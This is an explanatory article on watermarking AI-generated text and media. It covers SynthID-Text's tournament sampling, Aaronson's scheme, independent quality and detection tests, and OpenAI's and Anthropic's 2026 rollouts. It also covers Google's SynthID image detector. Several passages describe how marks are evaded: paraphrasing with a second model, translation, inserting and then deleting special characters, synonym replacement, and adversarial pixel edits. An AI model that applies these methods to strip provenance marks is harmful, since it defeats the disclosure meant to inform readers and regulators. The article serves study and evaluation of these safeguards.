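Each token adds 1 to the score on average in unmarked text, and more in marked text, where the chosen tokens tend to have a high *r*. A choice between two equally likely words adds 1.5 on average, and 200 such choices put the score about 7 standard deviations above chance. A token that the model was certain to write still adds 1 on average.

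Aaronson proved a bound on the number of tokens the detector needs, which grows with 1/δ² × log(1/α), where δ here means the average entropy per token and α the error rate the provider accepts. Going from one error in a hundred to one in ten thousand only doubles the required length, but halving the entropy quadruples it. The OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed enough for it to give a reasonable signal. Aaronson named the method the Gumbel Softmax Scheme in a later talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, but researchers usually call it Gumbel sampling.

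### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) kept keyed randomness but changed how the software uses it. The software hashes the key with the last four tokens to get a seed, then uses the seed to compute *m* values, called *g*-values, for every token in the vocabulary. Each *g*-value is 0 or 1 with equal chance and belongs to one layer of a knockout tournament.

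The software then draws 2ᵐ candidates from the model's probability distribution, so a likely word may appear many times. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher first-layer value in each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the winners and compares their second-layer values, and so on until one candidate remains, which becomes the next token. Because every candidate came from the model's distribution, the tournament cannot produce a word that the model would never have written.

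Suppose there is a single layer, "big" and "large" are equally likely, and the software draws two candidates. Half the time it draws the same word twice, and the winner's key value averages 0.5, as in unmarked text. The other half of the time it draws one of each, and the winner's value is 1 unless both words have a 0, so it averages 0.75. The overall average is 0.625. Over 200 such choices, the average for unmarked text has a standard deviation of 0.5/√200, or 0.035, so marked text lies about 3.5 standard deviations above the 0.5 expected by chance. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 5,000 tries.

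Real text has far fewer free choices. If only 50 of the 200 choices are even and the model has no choice in the other 150, the excess drops to 0.9 standard deviations, because the forced words add noise but no signal. Slightly uncertain words help little. When one word has a probability of 99%, the winner's average value is 0.505, so matching 200 even choices would take about 128,000 of these.

More layers extract more evidence from the same choice. The detector's simplest score averages over all of them:

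score = (1/*mT*) Σₜ Σₗ *g*ₗ(*x*ₜ, *r*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *r*ₜ the seed there. Each layer uses up some of the entropy, however. In the "big" and "large" example, the first layer often leaves one word ahead of the other, so the second layer has a less even choice to work with and its average value is 0.609. Two layers therefore bring 200 choices to 4.7 standard deviations, a little under the 5.0 that two equally strong layers would give. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers. That would mean more than a billion candidates per token, but the software can get the same result by adjusting the probabilities layer by layer. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, marking made generation 0.57% slower.

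A detector does better if it gives more weight to early layers, which carry more evidence, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains. Dathathri and colleagues also trained a detector on examples of marked and unmarked text, and used it for most of their experiments. With this detector, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme in texts of the same length, especially when entropy was low.

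A detector based on averages can give a calculated p-value, but Dathathri and colleagues set the thresholds for their detection rates by measuring scores on human-written answers. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents another text watermark, objects that SynthID-Text has no guaranteed false positive rate, because a false positive in a legal dispute can amount to a wrongful accusation. The objection is fair for the trained detector, whose threshold, like OpenStamp's, may not hold for other kinds of text.

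### What distortion-free sampling guarantees

Researchers call a mark distortion-free, or non-distortionary, if it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over the possible keys. Aaronson's scheme has this property, and so does a tournament with two candidates per match. When a match is between two different words, the key is equally likely to favour either, so neither becomes more likely on average. In the 99-to-1 example, the unlikely word still appears 1% of the time.

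With three candidates per match, it would appear 1.2% of the time, because a rare word that meets two copies of a common one wins five matches in twelve instead of the one in three it should. In return, the signal is stronger. In the "big" and "large" example, the winner's average value rises from 0.625 to about 0.69. Dathathri and colleagues offer this setting for providers who will accept some loss of quality for better detection, but Google did not choose it for Gemini.

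Even when each token's odds are right on average, the odds of a whole response can be wrong. If the same four tokens occur twice, the seed is the same, so the key favours the same words again, and the text can fall into a loop. The software therefore leaves a token unmarked if the four tokens before it have already been used as a context in the response. This is called repeated context masking. If the provider also counts contexts from the prompt, text that the model copies from the prompt carries no mark, as *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) demonstrated on an open model. With masking, every possible response is exactly as likely, averaged over keys, as it would have been without the mark. This guarantee is weaker than cryptographic undetectability, which concerns what someone without the key could notice from many responses.

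A provider, however, uses one key or a few rather than averaging over all keys. If a thousand people send the same prompt, the software starts from the same context each time, computes the same seed and favours the same words. Without a mark, two people would get the same word, "big" or "large", half the time. When the key gives the two words different values, one tournament layer makes the favoured word win three times in four, and the two people get the same word 62.5% of the time. Including the contexts where both words have the same value, agreement averages 56%. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates a general theorem from the SynthID-Text paper's supplement that a layer always increases the expected agreement unless the model had only one possible word, and that further layers increase it more.

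Aaronson's scheme has the most extreme form of this problem. Once the key is fixed, it involves no randomness, so the same prompt would always get the same answer. He suggested mixing in some true randomness, which weakens the mark. Dathathri and colleagues found that both schemes reduce variety, and that SynthID-Text loses less of it for a given detection rate. A provider can also store contexts from earlier responses and skip the marking when they recur, but then less of the text carries a mark. A user who asks only one question will never notice the reduced variety, but one who asks for the same short story fifty times to choose the best might.

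### Google's comparison in Gemini

Dathathri and colleagues tested the mark's effect on quality with live users. They sent a random fraction of Gemini's queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, and compared how often users clicked thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the marked model, but neither was statistically significant.

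This is good evidence that marking did not make individual answers noticeably worse. But Google ran the experiment on its own product and reported only totals, so outsiders cannot check the result or see whether some group, such as programmers, had a different experience. Clicks on individual answers also cannot show whether answers became less varied, which is the one drawback the theory predicts.

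In a smaller study, human raters compared Gemma 7B's marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Dathathri and colleagues published the answers and ratings, so others can check the result.

### An outside test of the published method

Google has released the code for SynthID-Text, so outsiders can run the method on open-weight models. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) did this in *Watermarks Without Verification*, using the distortion-free setting on two mid-sized chat models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran it in autumn 2026, after Claude users had complained that a watermark would spoil their text, particularly their code.

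Nemecek and colleagues had each model write three answers to each of 500 open-ended prompts. The first had the mark. The second had no mark but started from the same random seed, so any difference between the two came from the mark. The third had no mark and a different seed, which showed how much two unmarked answers differ anyway. They did the same with 364 programming problems, taking ten samples per problem. They decided beforehand what would count as no real difference: a change in perplexity of at most 5%, a win rate between 0.45 and 0.55 when another language model compared the answers blind, and a change of at most five percentage points in the share of programs that passed their tests.

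| Measure | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose: change in perplexity from the mark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Prose: change in perplexity from a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Prose: win rate of marked answers | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| Code: marked programs that passed | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code: unmarked programs that passed | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Prose recognised at 200 tokens, 1% false positives | 39% | 39% |
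| Prose recognised at 400 tokens, 1% false positives | 59% | 56% |
| Prose: chance that a marked text outscores an unmarked one | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Code: chance that a marked program outscores an unmarked one | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The mark changed prose no more than a new seed did, and marked and unmarked answers were as similar in meaning as two unmarked answers were. On code, Gemma did equally well with and without the mark, while Llama lost 3.1 points. That loss is probably real, because the confidence interval excludes zero and a new seed caused no comparable change. The interval also extends slightly past the five-point limit, so the test did not establish equivalence for Llama. Still, a loss of a few points on one of two models is much smaller than the complaints suggested. Nemecek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a green-list mark on every token lowered the share of working programs,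 and marking only the high-entropy tokens mostly fixed this.

The detection figures are more discouraging. At 400 tokens, or roughly 300 English words, the detector missed more than 40% of marked texts while flagging 1% of unmarked ones. If a teacher tested 1,000 essays of that length and 100 were marked, the detector would flag 56 to 59 of the marked essays and about nine of the 900 unmarked ones.

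Detection of the mark on code was little better than chance, which would score 0.5 on the measure in the last row. Programs leave the model few free choices, and they are short, with fewer than 1% of Gemma's reaching 200 tokens. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the mark. On code, the mark therefore mostly fails to help the provider recognise the output, and it has little effect on the user.

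These results are for the published method with a simple detector that averages the key values, not for any deployed product. The released code also includes a trained detector, which should detect more watermarked text. The prompts were in English, and a language model did the judging instead of people. Gemini and Claude are different models, and neither company has published the settings an outsider would need to reproduce its system.

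The 39% here is still far below the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported for texts of the same length, even though their detector allowed far fewer false positives. Part of the gap comes from the green-list scheme, which shifts the odds of each word and so leaves a stronger signal. Part of it probably comes from the models, because a text watermark depends on uncertainty about the next word. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger and more advanced models tend to have less of this uncertainty, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further.

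### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Light editing weakens the signal without erasing it. In the version of SynthID-Text that Dathathri and colleagues tested, a token's key values depend on that token and the four before it, so changing one word spoils the evidence at up to five positions. If someone replaces one token in ten at random, a token and its four predecessors all survive with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The detector then has about as much evidence as it would from an unedited text a third as long. That hardly matters for a long report, but it may hide the mark in a 300-word post. Moving whole paragraphs does almost no damage, because only the tokens at the joins have different tokens before them.

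A mark based on a shorter context would survive editing better. The green-list scheme looks back only one token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that an editor who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens out of 1,000 in the most damaging way still leaves a strict green-list text more than 6 standard deviations above chance. They estimate that an editor would have to change about a quarter of the tokens in a long text to remove the mark. But a short context makes the favoured combinations recur more often, and people may notice them. In the AXRP interview, Aaronson advised guessing how often an editor will change a word, then making the sequence as long as possible while keeping it shorter than that interval.

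Paraphrase does far more damage because it replaces both the words and their contexts. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites WaterPark, a 2025 comparison of ten text watermarks by Liang and colleagues. In that comparison, moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from 99.8% on untouched text to 49.8%. A single rewrite by ChatGPT brought the detection rates of all ten methods below 30%.

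Tamim and Khan's own small experiment gave worse figures. They marked 30 texts with an open-source version of SynthID-Text and had a small language model paraphrase them. Of 59 usable rewrites of texts that the detector had recognised, 58 lost the mark. Those 59 came from only six originals, because the detector had missed the other 24 before paraphrasing. The detector reported "uncertain" for any score within 0.03 of the chance average and did not narrow that band for longer texts. It also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a poorly chosen threshold as well as the mark's fragility. In an earlier trial in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025), paraphrasing defeated detection in four cases out of five, according to Tamim and Khan.

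Translation replaces every token, and Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the mark does not survive it. Aaronson had anticipated this in the AXRP interview, where he gave the example of a student who asks for an essay in French and runs it through Google Translate. He could imagine a mark in the ideas or style that would survive translation, but he doubted that anyone would want a model restricted to one way of writing.

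In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson argued that a text watermark would hinder most misuse, because nearly every harmful use he could think of required hiding the model's involvement. But a propagandist can get around the watermark by having a second model paraphrase thousands of posts at little cost.

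## Whether to mark chatbot text: OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI, where Aaronson developed his scheme, had a text watermark ready for ChatGPT by about mid-2023 but did not release it. Anthropic began marking Claude's text in August 2026, when the European Union's AI Act began requiring machine-readable marks. Two months later OpenAI followed with a new mark and a much narrower rollout. All three watermarks are of the same kind, in which a secret key influences the choice of words.

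### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's tool in August 2024, after its reporters had seen internal documents. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* reproduces the article's main passage. An insider told the newspaper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button." The tool had been ready for about a year, and staff had argued for roughly two years about whether to release it.

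Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI scraps ChatGPT watermarking plans* reports that the documents described the method as 99.9% effective. A newsletter item, *OpenAI’s unreleased ChatGPT detector*, adds the condition that ChatGPT must have written enough new text. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the texts and the false positive rate.

OpenAI also commissioned a worldwide survey in April 2023, in which supporters of an AI-detection tool outnumbered opponents four to one, according to the Journal passage that Willison (2024) quotes. But Search Engine Journal reports that almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if OpenAI watermarked its text. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) suggests that OpenAI was probably worried about its business. Yet in the summer of 2023, OpenAI and other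 companies had promised the White House that they would develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated. The promise included watermarking as an example, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

OpenAI gave its own account on 4 August 2024, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said it had put images, audio and video first because people generally consider them riskier, and that it was still weighing the text watermark against alternatives. The update does not mention losing users.

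OpenAI's main technical worry was evasion. The mark withstood local changes, which for OpenAI included some paraphrasing, but was weaker against changes to the whole text, such as translation or a rewrite by another model. OpenAI also described a trick that needs no second tool. The user asks the chatbot to put a special character between all the words, then deletes the characters. In a scheme like Aaronson's, deleting them changes the context of every word, so the detector finds only chance agreement. OpenAI called this kind of evasion trivial for bad actors.

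OpenAI also feared that the mark would burden some groups more than others, such as non-native English speakers, who might face stigma for using AI as a writing aid. This differs from the better-known complaint that passive detectors mistake non-native speakers' own writing for a machine's. A watermark detector looks for a key rather than a style, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, so plain vocabulary does not trigger it. OpenAI's concern was about people who had used ChatGPT, because even a correct detection could hurt them if a teacher or employer took it as proof of cheating.

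There was also so much text that even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms. OpenAI was therefore looking into signed metadata, which it expected to give no false positives. But metadata has to stay attached to the text, and people routinely copy a chatbot's answer and paste it somewhere else.

The ease of evading detection is a weak reason to withhold the tool altogether, since most users would probably never try. The risk to honest writers is a better reason. A more accurate detector would only partly reduce that risk, because fewer false positives would not help non-native speakers whose chatbot use is correctly detected.

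### OpenAI's narrower release in October 2026

By August 2026 OpenAI had signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act's marking rules. It said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that it was working to extend its provenance measures to text. On 5 October it announced the result, a new watermark called textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, over the following weeks, OpenAI would start marking text for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and of Codex, its coding tool. Developers anywhere who use OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software calls its models, can turn marking on for some models, but it is off by default. OpenAI declined to make marking the default worldwide, saying that the regional approach gave it "room to learn from real-world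 use and feedback".

In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper interview, Li Xiang, the technical paper's first author, explains the method with an example in which the unmarked model would continue "The weather today is" with "warm" or "cold" with equal probability. Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys stays at 50%. Some randomness remains even when the key and the context are fixed, so two people who send the same prompt would get the same word 58% of the time, compared with 50% without a mark and 100% under Aaronson's scheme.

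TextGrain measures this loss of freedom as a loss of entropy and lets the provider set a limit on it. In the example, the choice has 1 bit of entropy before marking and 0.88 bits after, a loss of 0.12 bits. A higher limit gives a stronger signal but less varied answers.

In OpenAI's tests, with a target of 1% false positives, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from. Replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms lowered the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

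Someone willing to replace enough words with synonyms can therefore still defeat the mark, so OpenAI's 2024 objection remains. The law has changed since then, and OpenAI presents textGrain as a response to it.

### Anthropic's worldwide rollout

Anthropic signed the code in July 2026. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* reports that Anthropic updated a help page on 10 August to explain how it would mark text and files. A technical post followed on 14 August. Every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August would mark its text from the day of its launch, and users would be unable to switch the mark off. The mark applies in all of Anthropic's products, through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in every country where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic said it was marking text worldwide because it did not yet have a durable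 way to limit the mark to one region.

Providers had until 2 December to make older models comply with the law, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that mark their text, from the new Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3.

For six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5), Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable if someone changes the temperature, top_k or top_p from its default. Top_k restricts the draw to the *k* most likely tokens, and top_p restricts it to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. All three settings affect how much choice the software has. With top_k at 1, for example, it always writes the most likely token, so there is no draw in which to place a mark. Anthropic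 gives no such warning for the other 13 models.

Anyone can use a free public page to check a file for Claude's Content Credentials, but most people can't check text for Claude's watermark, as Stellman (2026) noted in November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection API. In December the API was still in private preview, open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some companies that must check their own Claude output to comply with the Act also have access. The list does not include freelance writers whose clients accuse them of using Claude.

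OpenAI similarly restricts its text detector to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. A study for the European Commission, published in May 2026, had proposed criteria for judging text marks that included how easily people can verify them and interpret the result, and whether one detector could serve all providers. Neither company's text detector does well on those criteria.

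OpenAI had no legal duty to mark text in 2024, so the contrast between its decision then and Anthropic's in 2026 does not show a difference in principle. A fairer comparison is October 2026, when both companies were under the same law and OpenAI chose to mark much less than Anthropic.

### Users' objections and Anthropic's answers

Many Claude users were angry. Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions with thousands of participants and press reports of cancelled subscriptions. Within a week of the announcement, a tool advertised as removing the mark had received more than 10,000 stars (user endorsements) on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

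The table lists the main objections with Anthropic's answers. The last column gives the evidence that Nemecek and colleagues say would settle each dispute as it applies to Claude.

| Subject | Objection | Anthropic's answer | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | The mark makes answers worse, especially code | It has no practical effect on quality or content | Answers from the same Claude model with and without the mark |
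| Surveillance | The mark secretly identifies the user | It carries nothing about a person, organisation or chat | An independent audit of how Anthropic assigns its keys |
| Removal | It is easy to remove and so useless, or impossible to remove and so inescapable | Light editing probably leaves it in place, and a complete rewrite removes it | Standard editing tests run against Anthropic's own detector |
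| Edited human text | A person's own writing may test positive after Claude has tidied it | A few corrections carry little or no mark, and heavier editing carries more | Detector results for human text that Claude has edited |

#### Claims that outsiders can test

Anthropic also says that it adds no hidden characters and that the mark uses no extra tokens. Anyone can check this by examining the text character by character and reading the token count the API reports. Nemecek and colleagues note that the checks so far are consistent with Anthropic's claims. The suspicion of hidden characters had a precedent in 2025, when users found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI explained as a by-product of training.

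Outsiders can test the effect on quality only with the published method, and only on models they can download. Tests on Gemma and Llama suggest that the most prominent complaint about quality is exaggerated, but Anthropic could be running a different version of the method at a different strength.

#### Claims that need Anthropic's cooperation

Users cannot switch Claude's mark off, so only Anthropic can produce matching answers with and without it. Nemecek and colleagues say that doing so would take little more than changing a setting, and they therefore regard the missing evidence as Anthropic's choice.

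The dispute over removal also depends on a detector that outsiders cannot query freely. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a mark cannot be both easy to remove and inescapable, and they take the popularity of both complaints as a sign that the debate lacks shared evidence. But both complaints can be partly right about different people. Someone determined to remove the mark can have another model rewrite the text, while someone who uses Claude openly and edits lightly will probably leave the mark in place.

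Marking is most likely to cause trouble for ordinary users when a chatbot edits text that a person wrote. Axios gives the example of press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate a press release. The risk is probably small for proofreading. Suppose Claude returns 400 tokens, of which 380 repeat the original and 20 are choices between two equally likely alternatives. With a single layer of SynthID-Text's tournament, those 20 choices would raise the score by a quarter of a standard deviation, far too little to detect. More layers would raise it further, but the copied words would still dilute the signal.

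When Claude translates an article, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a mark even though all the ideas are the author's. Anthropic accepts that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. How often the detector flags edited human writing is unknown. A standard false positive rate doesn't measure this, because testers calculate it using text with no mark.

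#### Claims that need an auditor

Experiments on Claude's text can't show whether Anthropic uses its watermark to track users. The published form of SynthID-Text carries no message, and Anthropic says that nothing in its mark or its key would reveal a user. But even without a message, a provider could identify the customer behind a suspicious text by giving each customer a different key and checking which one fits. Nemecek and colleagues explain that one shared key and thousands of separate keys look the same from outside. Settling the question would therefore require an independent inspection of how Anthropic creates, assigns and stores its keys.

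### The releases and audits that researchers want

Nemecek and colleagues turn these gaps into five requests:

- Providers should release matching outputs with and without the mark, along with a detector that reports its score and the thresholds it uses for a verdict.
- Providers should disclose which version of the method they run, how strong it is, and whether they switch it off where the model has little choice.
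- Accredited auditors should examine key management. Providers should also publish the detector's error rates, and people should be able to dispute a result without relying on the provider alone.
- Regulators or standards bodies should agree on a common test, with separate results for each language and type of content.
- All providers should offer a common interface, so that one request can check a text against every provider's mark.

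A provider could meet the first two requests alone. The rest need institutions that do not yet exist.

The second request matters most for code. Anthropic says it does not apply the mark where only one answer is right, and code generally carries less of it. It has not disclosed how it decides which text to leave unmarked, or how much of Claude's output that is. The duty to make output detectable covers code as well as prose, so a provider could announce that it marks everything while much of its code carries no usable signal.

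Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the mark's settings would not help people remove it, because paraphrasing works whether or not they know the settings. A public detector that reports scores is riskier, since someone could edit a text and watch the score fall. They allow for a compromise in which only accredited parties see the scores. That protects the mark better, but the accused freelance writer would still need somebody else to run the test.

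Mistral, a French AI company, showed on 2 December that a provider can publish more. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a text watermark that builds on Gumbel sampling and uses several hidden sets of keys to keep answers varied. Its detector needs no calibration on sample texts and gives conservative p-values, so the real chance of a false alarm should not exceed the stated one. Mistral reports detecting 91% to 95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This partly meets the request for stated error rates, but outsiders still can't see how a provider assigns its keys.

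### What the marks do about misuse

The AI Act's rule is about disclosure, which a mark can serve even if nearly all the marked text is harmless. To control misuse, a provider needs the mark to be on the harmful text and somebody to test that text and act on the result.

Anthropic's rollout is clearly better at marking harmful text. It covers the API, which is the convenient route for anyone who wants to produce spam or propaganda in bulk. OpenAI leaves API output unmarked unless the customer asks for the mark, and a customer who plans to break the rules has no reason to ask. ChatGPT's text is also unmarked by default when the user is outside the EU, even if the intended readers are inside it. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no regional switch, so its advantage here is more or less accidental.

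Not everyone who can read the text can test it. Schools can apply for Anthropic's detector, which might help with cheating, the misuse that dominated the 2024 debate about ChatGPT. Anthropic's list of eligible groups doesn't name social networks, where fake accounts post their text. Either company can run its own detector on text that people send it. But both companies say a positive result doesn't identify the user, so the company would still have to find the user's account some other way.

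Offenders might also move to models that carry no mark. The evidence is thin and mostly concerns ordinary users. The 30% in OpenAI's survey were predicting their own behavior, and the people who cancelled Claude subscriptions in August were protesting in public. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* cites analysts at the research firm Gartner who expect that transparency rules may lead more employees to use AI tools their employer has not approved. None of this shows what scammers or propagandists did. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* predicted that watermarks would help mainly with content from popular models and be of limited use where the stakes are high.

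Offenders may not need to switch completely, however. An offender who prefers Claude's or ChatGPT's writing can keep using it and have a small unmarked model reword the result. This is less of a sacrifice than giving up the better model, so rewording may well be more common than switching. Open-weight models suit the purpose because their users can skip the marking step.

The law has made it somewhat harder to find an unmarked service. In 2024 a ChatGPT user who disliked watermarks could have switched to a rival. By August 2026 about 190 organisations had signed the code, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But OpenAI's API still supplies unmarked text by default.

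## A public detector for marked images, video and audio: SynthID Detector

OpenAI and Anthropic let only approved groups test text for their marks, but Google now lets the public test images, video and audio. On 7 October 2026 it opened SynthID Detector, a free website previously limited to journalists, researchers and other testers. Anyone who signs in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account can upload a file and learn whether it carries a SynthID mark. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and will later recognise Apple's. Before the site opened to everyone, people needed a separate checker for each company. Simons (2026) explains in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Gemini finds only Google's marks and OpenAI's page finds only OpenAI's.

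### What the answers mean

The site gives one of two answers, which Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, drawing on the site's FAQ. "Watermark detected" means that an AI model that uses SynthID probably made or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means that the site found no confident signal, which does not rule out AI. The answer applies to an image as a whole, but for video and audio the site also shows which segments carry the mark. Google admits that in very rare cases the detector finds a mark in an unmarked file.

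SynthID Detector gives a positive result both for a wholly invented scene and for a real photograph that someone retouched with an AI tool. Constantin (2026) points out in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that the site cannot distinguish the two.

Constantin reports that Google says it has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, along with 240,000 years of audio. *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* (Kitson, 2026) repeats Google's figure of more than a million checks a day in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, which does not include use of the new site. In May 2026 the total for images and videos was about 100 billion, so Google has since been marking more than half a billion a day. People therefore check at most one item for every few hundred that Google marks.

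### Training an encoder and a decoder together

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the image mark works. A neural network called the encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and a second network, the decoder, looks for those changes. The encoder is separate from the image generator, whereas PTW and Stable Signature train the mark into the generator itself. One encoder can therefore serve all of Google's current and future image models, and anyone checking an image does not need a different decoder for each model.

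The developers train the two networks together. At each step the encoder marks a picture, the software edits it at random (by cropping or compressing it, for example), and the decoder has to decide whether the result carries a mark. The decoder also sees unmarked pictures with the same edits. Training looks for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that minimise

E[ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1)], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

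Here *x* is the original picture, τ is the random edit and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The condition limits *d*, the visible difference between the original and marked pictures, to a small ε. If the decoder keeps missing marks after compression, the encoder learns to put them where compression does less damage.

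The decoder also reads a message, or payload, which Google can use to tell models and partner companies apart. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture. The decoder scores the presence of a mark separately from the message, so it can recognise a damaged picture as marked even when the message is unreadable.

A mark is hard to hide in some pictures, such as flat-coloured logos and nearly uniform images, because even a small change may be visible. Gowal and colleagues say a provider can choose to leave such pictures unmarked.

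Google extends the method to video by marking every frame. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes the soundtrack as marked separately, in the sound wave itself. Gemini's checker can therefore report, for example, a mark in the audio between ten and twenty seconds but none in the frames. This might happen if someone had put a generated voice over real footage.

### Finding the marked part of a picture

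A decoder can locate a mark within a picture if it scores each pixel or small region instead of the whole image. Developers can train it on pictures in which only some areas carry the mark. The high-scoring areas form a map of where the mark is. If someone pastes a marked, generated face into a real street scene, the map should highlight the face but not the street. WAM, a watermark from Meta that Gowal and colleagues used for comparison, produces such maps.

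Google's *SynthID Detector*, which introduced the detector to testers in 2025, said it could highlight the parts of a file most likely to carry a mark. The public site does this for segments of video and audio, but gives only a yes or no for an image. That is a pity, because a map of the marked areas could help people checking news photographs tell a retouched background from an invented event. It would not settle every case, since a tool might re-mark the whole picture after changing one corner, and a very small edit may carry no detectable mark.

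### How the detector reaches a verdict

Because the bits read from unmarked pictures often break the binomial test's assumptions, Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing each picture with a large set of real examples instead. For a set of *n* unmarked images,

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

Suppose the set has 9,999 images and four of them score at least as high as the suspicious picture. The p-value is then 5/10,000, or 0.0005. With *n* examples, the p-value can't fall below 1/(*n* + 1), so a provider that wants to allow only one false alarm in a million needs about a million examples. The examples also have to resemble what people upload.

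The provider can make a second comparison with marked images and decline to answer when the two comparisons are inconclusive. Google's public site gives only two answers, so uncertain cases presumably end up as "not detected". The Gemini app can also report that the result is unclear. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says this may happen because a picture has too little detail or an edit was too small.

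That page is less accurate about negative answers. It says that if Gemini finds no mark, Google's AI did not make or edit the file. This is not always true, because a mark may become undetectable after many alterations, as the page itself warns further down.

### Published results

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of marked photographs when the strength of each edit varied at random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its strongest. WAM, the best of the seven rival methods overall, detected 90.62% and 83.37% in the same two tests. The table shows the results for the strongest edits.

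| Type of edit | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 100.00% | 84.00% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| Text or logos placed on top | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Compression and other loss of quality | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| Cropping, rotation and other spatial changes | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several edits combined | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Edits damage the embedded message more easily than they prevent detection of the mark. After the strongest combined edits, the decoder read 89.5% of the bits correctly, so about 14 of the 136 were wrong. A provider that wants to recover a model or customer number from such a picture has to use some of the bits for redundancy.

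SynthID-O also added fewer visible flaws than any rival when raters inspected 1,000 generated pictures, each shown either with or without a mark.

These are strong results, but Google DeepMind tested its own product on edits it chose, and some rival developers had not trained their systems for those edits. The robustness test also used ordinary photographs, which are easier to mark than sketches or logos. Google has published no error rates for the public site.

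### The attackers Google had in mind

The results above concern edits made for ordinary reasons. Gowal and colleagues also consider attackers who want to remove a mark, forge one or change the message inside it. These attackers may try to copy the decoder or work out its secret keys. Their success depends on whether they have the networks' parameters, how many checks they can make, and whether they can get the same picture with and without the mark. Such a pair is especially useful because subtracting one picture from the other shows what the encoder changed.

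Attackers can search for a tiny change to the pixels that makes the decoder misclassify the image. They can run this search on a decoder of their own and hope the same change works on Google's. They can also have another image model redraw the picture, which may remove the mark.

Google's defences include training the decoder against some of these attacks and making each mark depend on the picture, so that a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues aim to make attacks through a service too expensive to carry out on a large scale, but they do not expect to stop a determined attacker who has the parameters. Their paper gives no success rates for deliberate attacks, so outsiders cannot judge from it how well the defences work.

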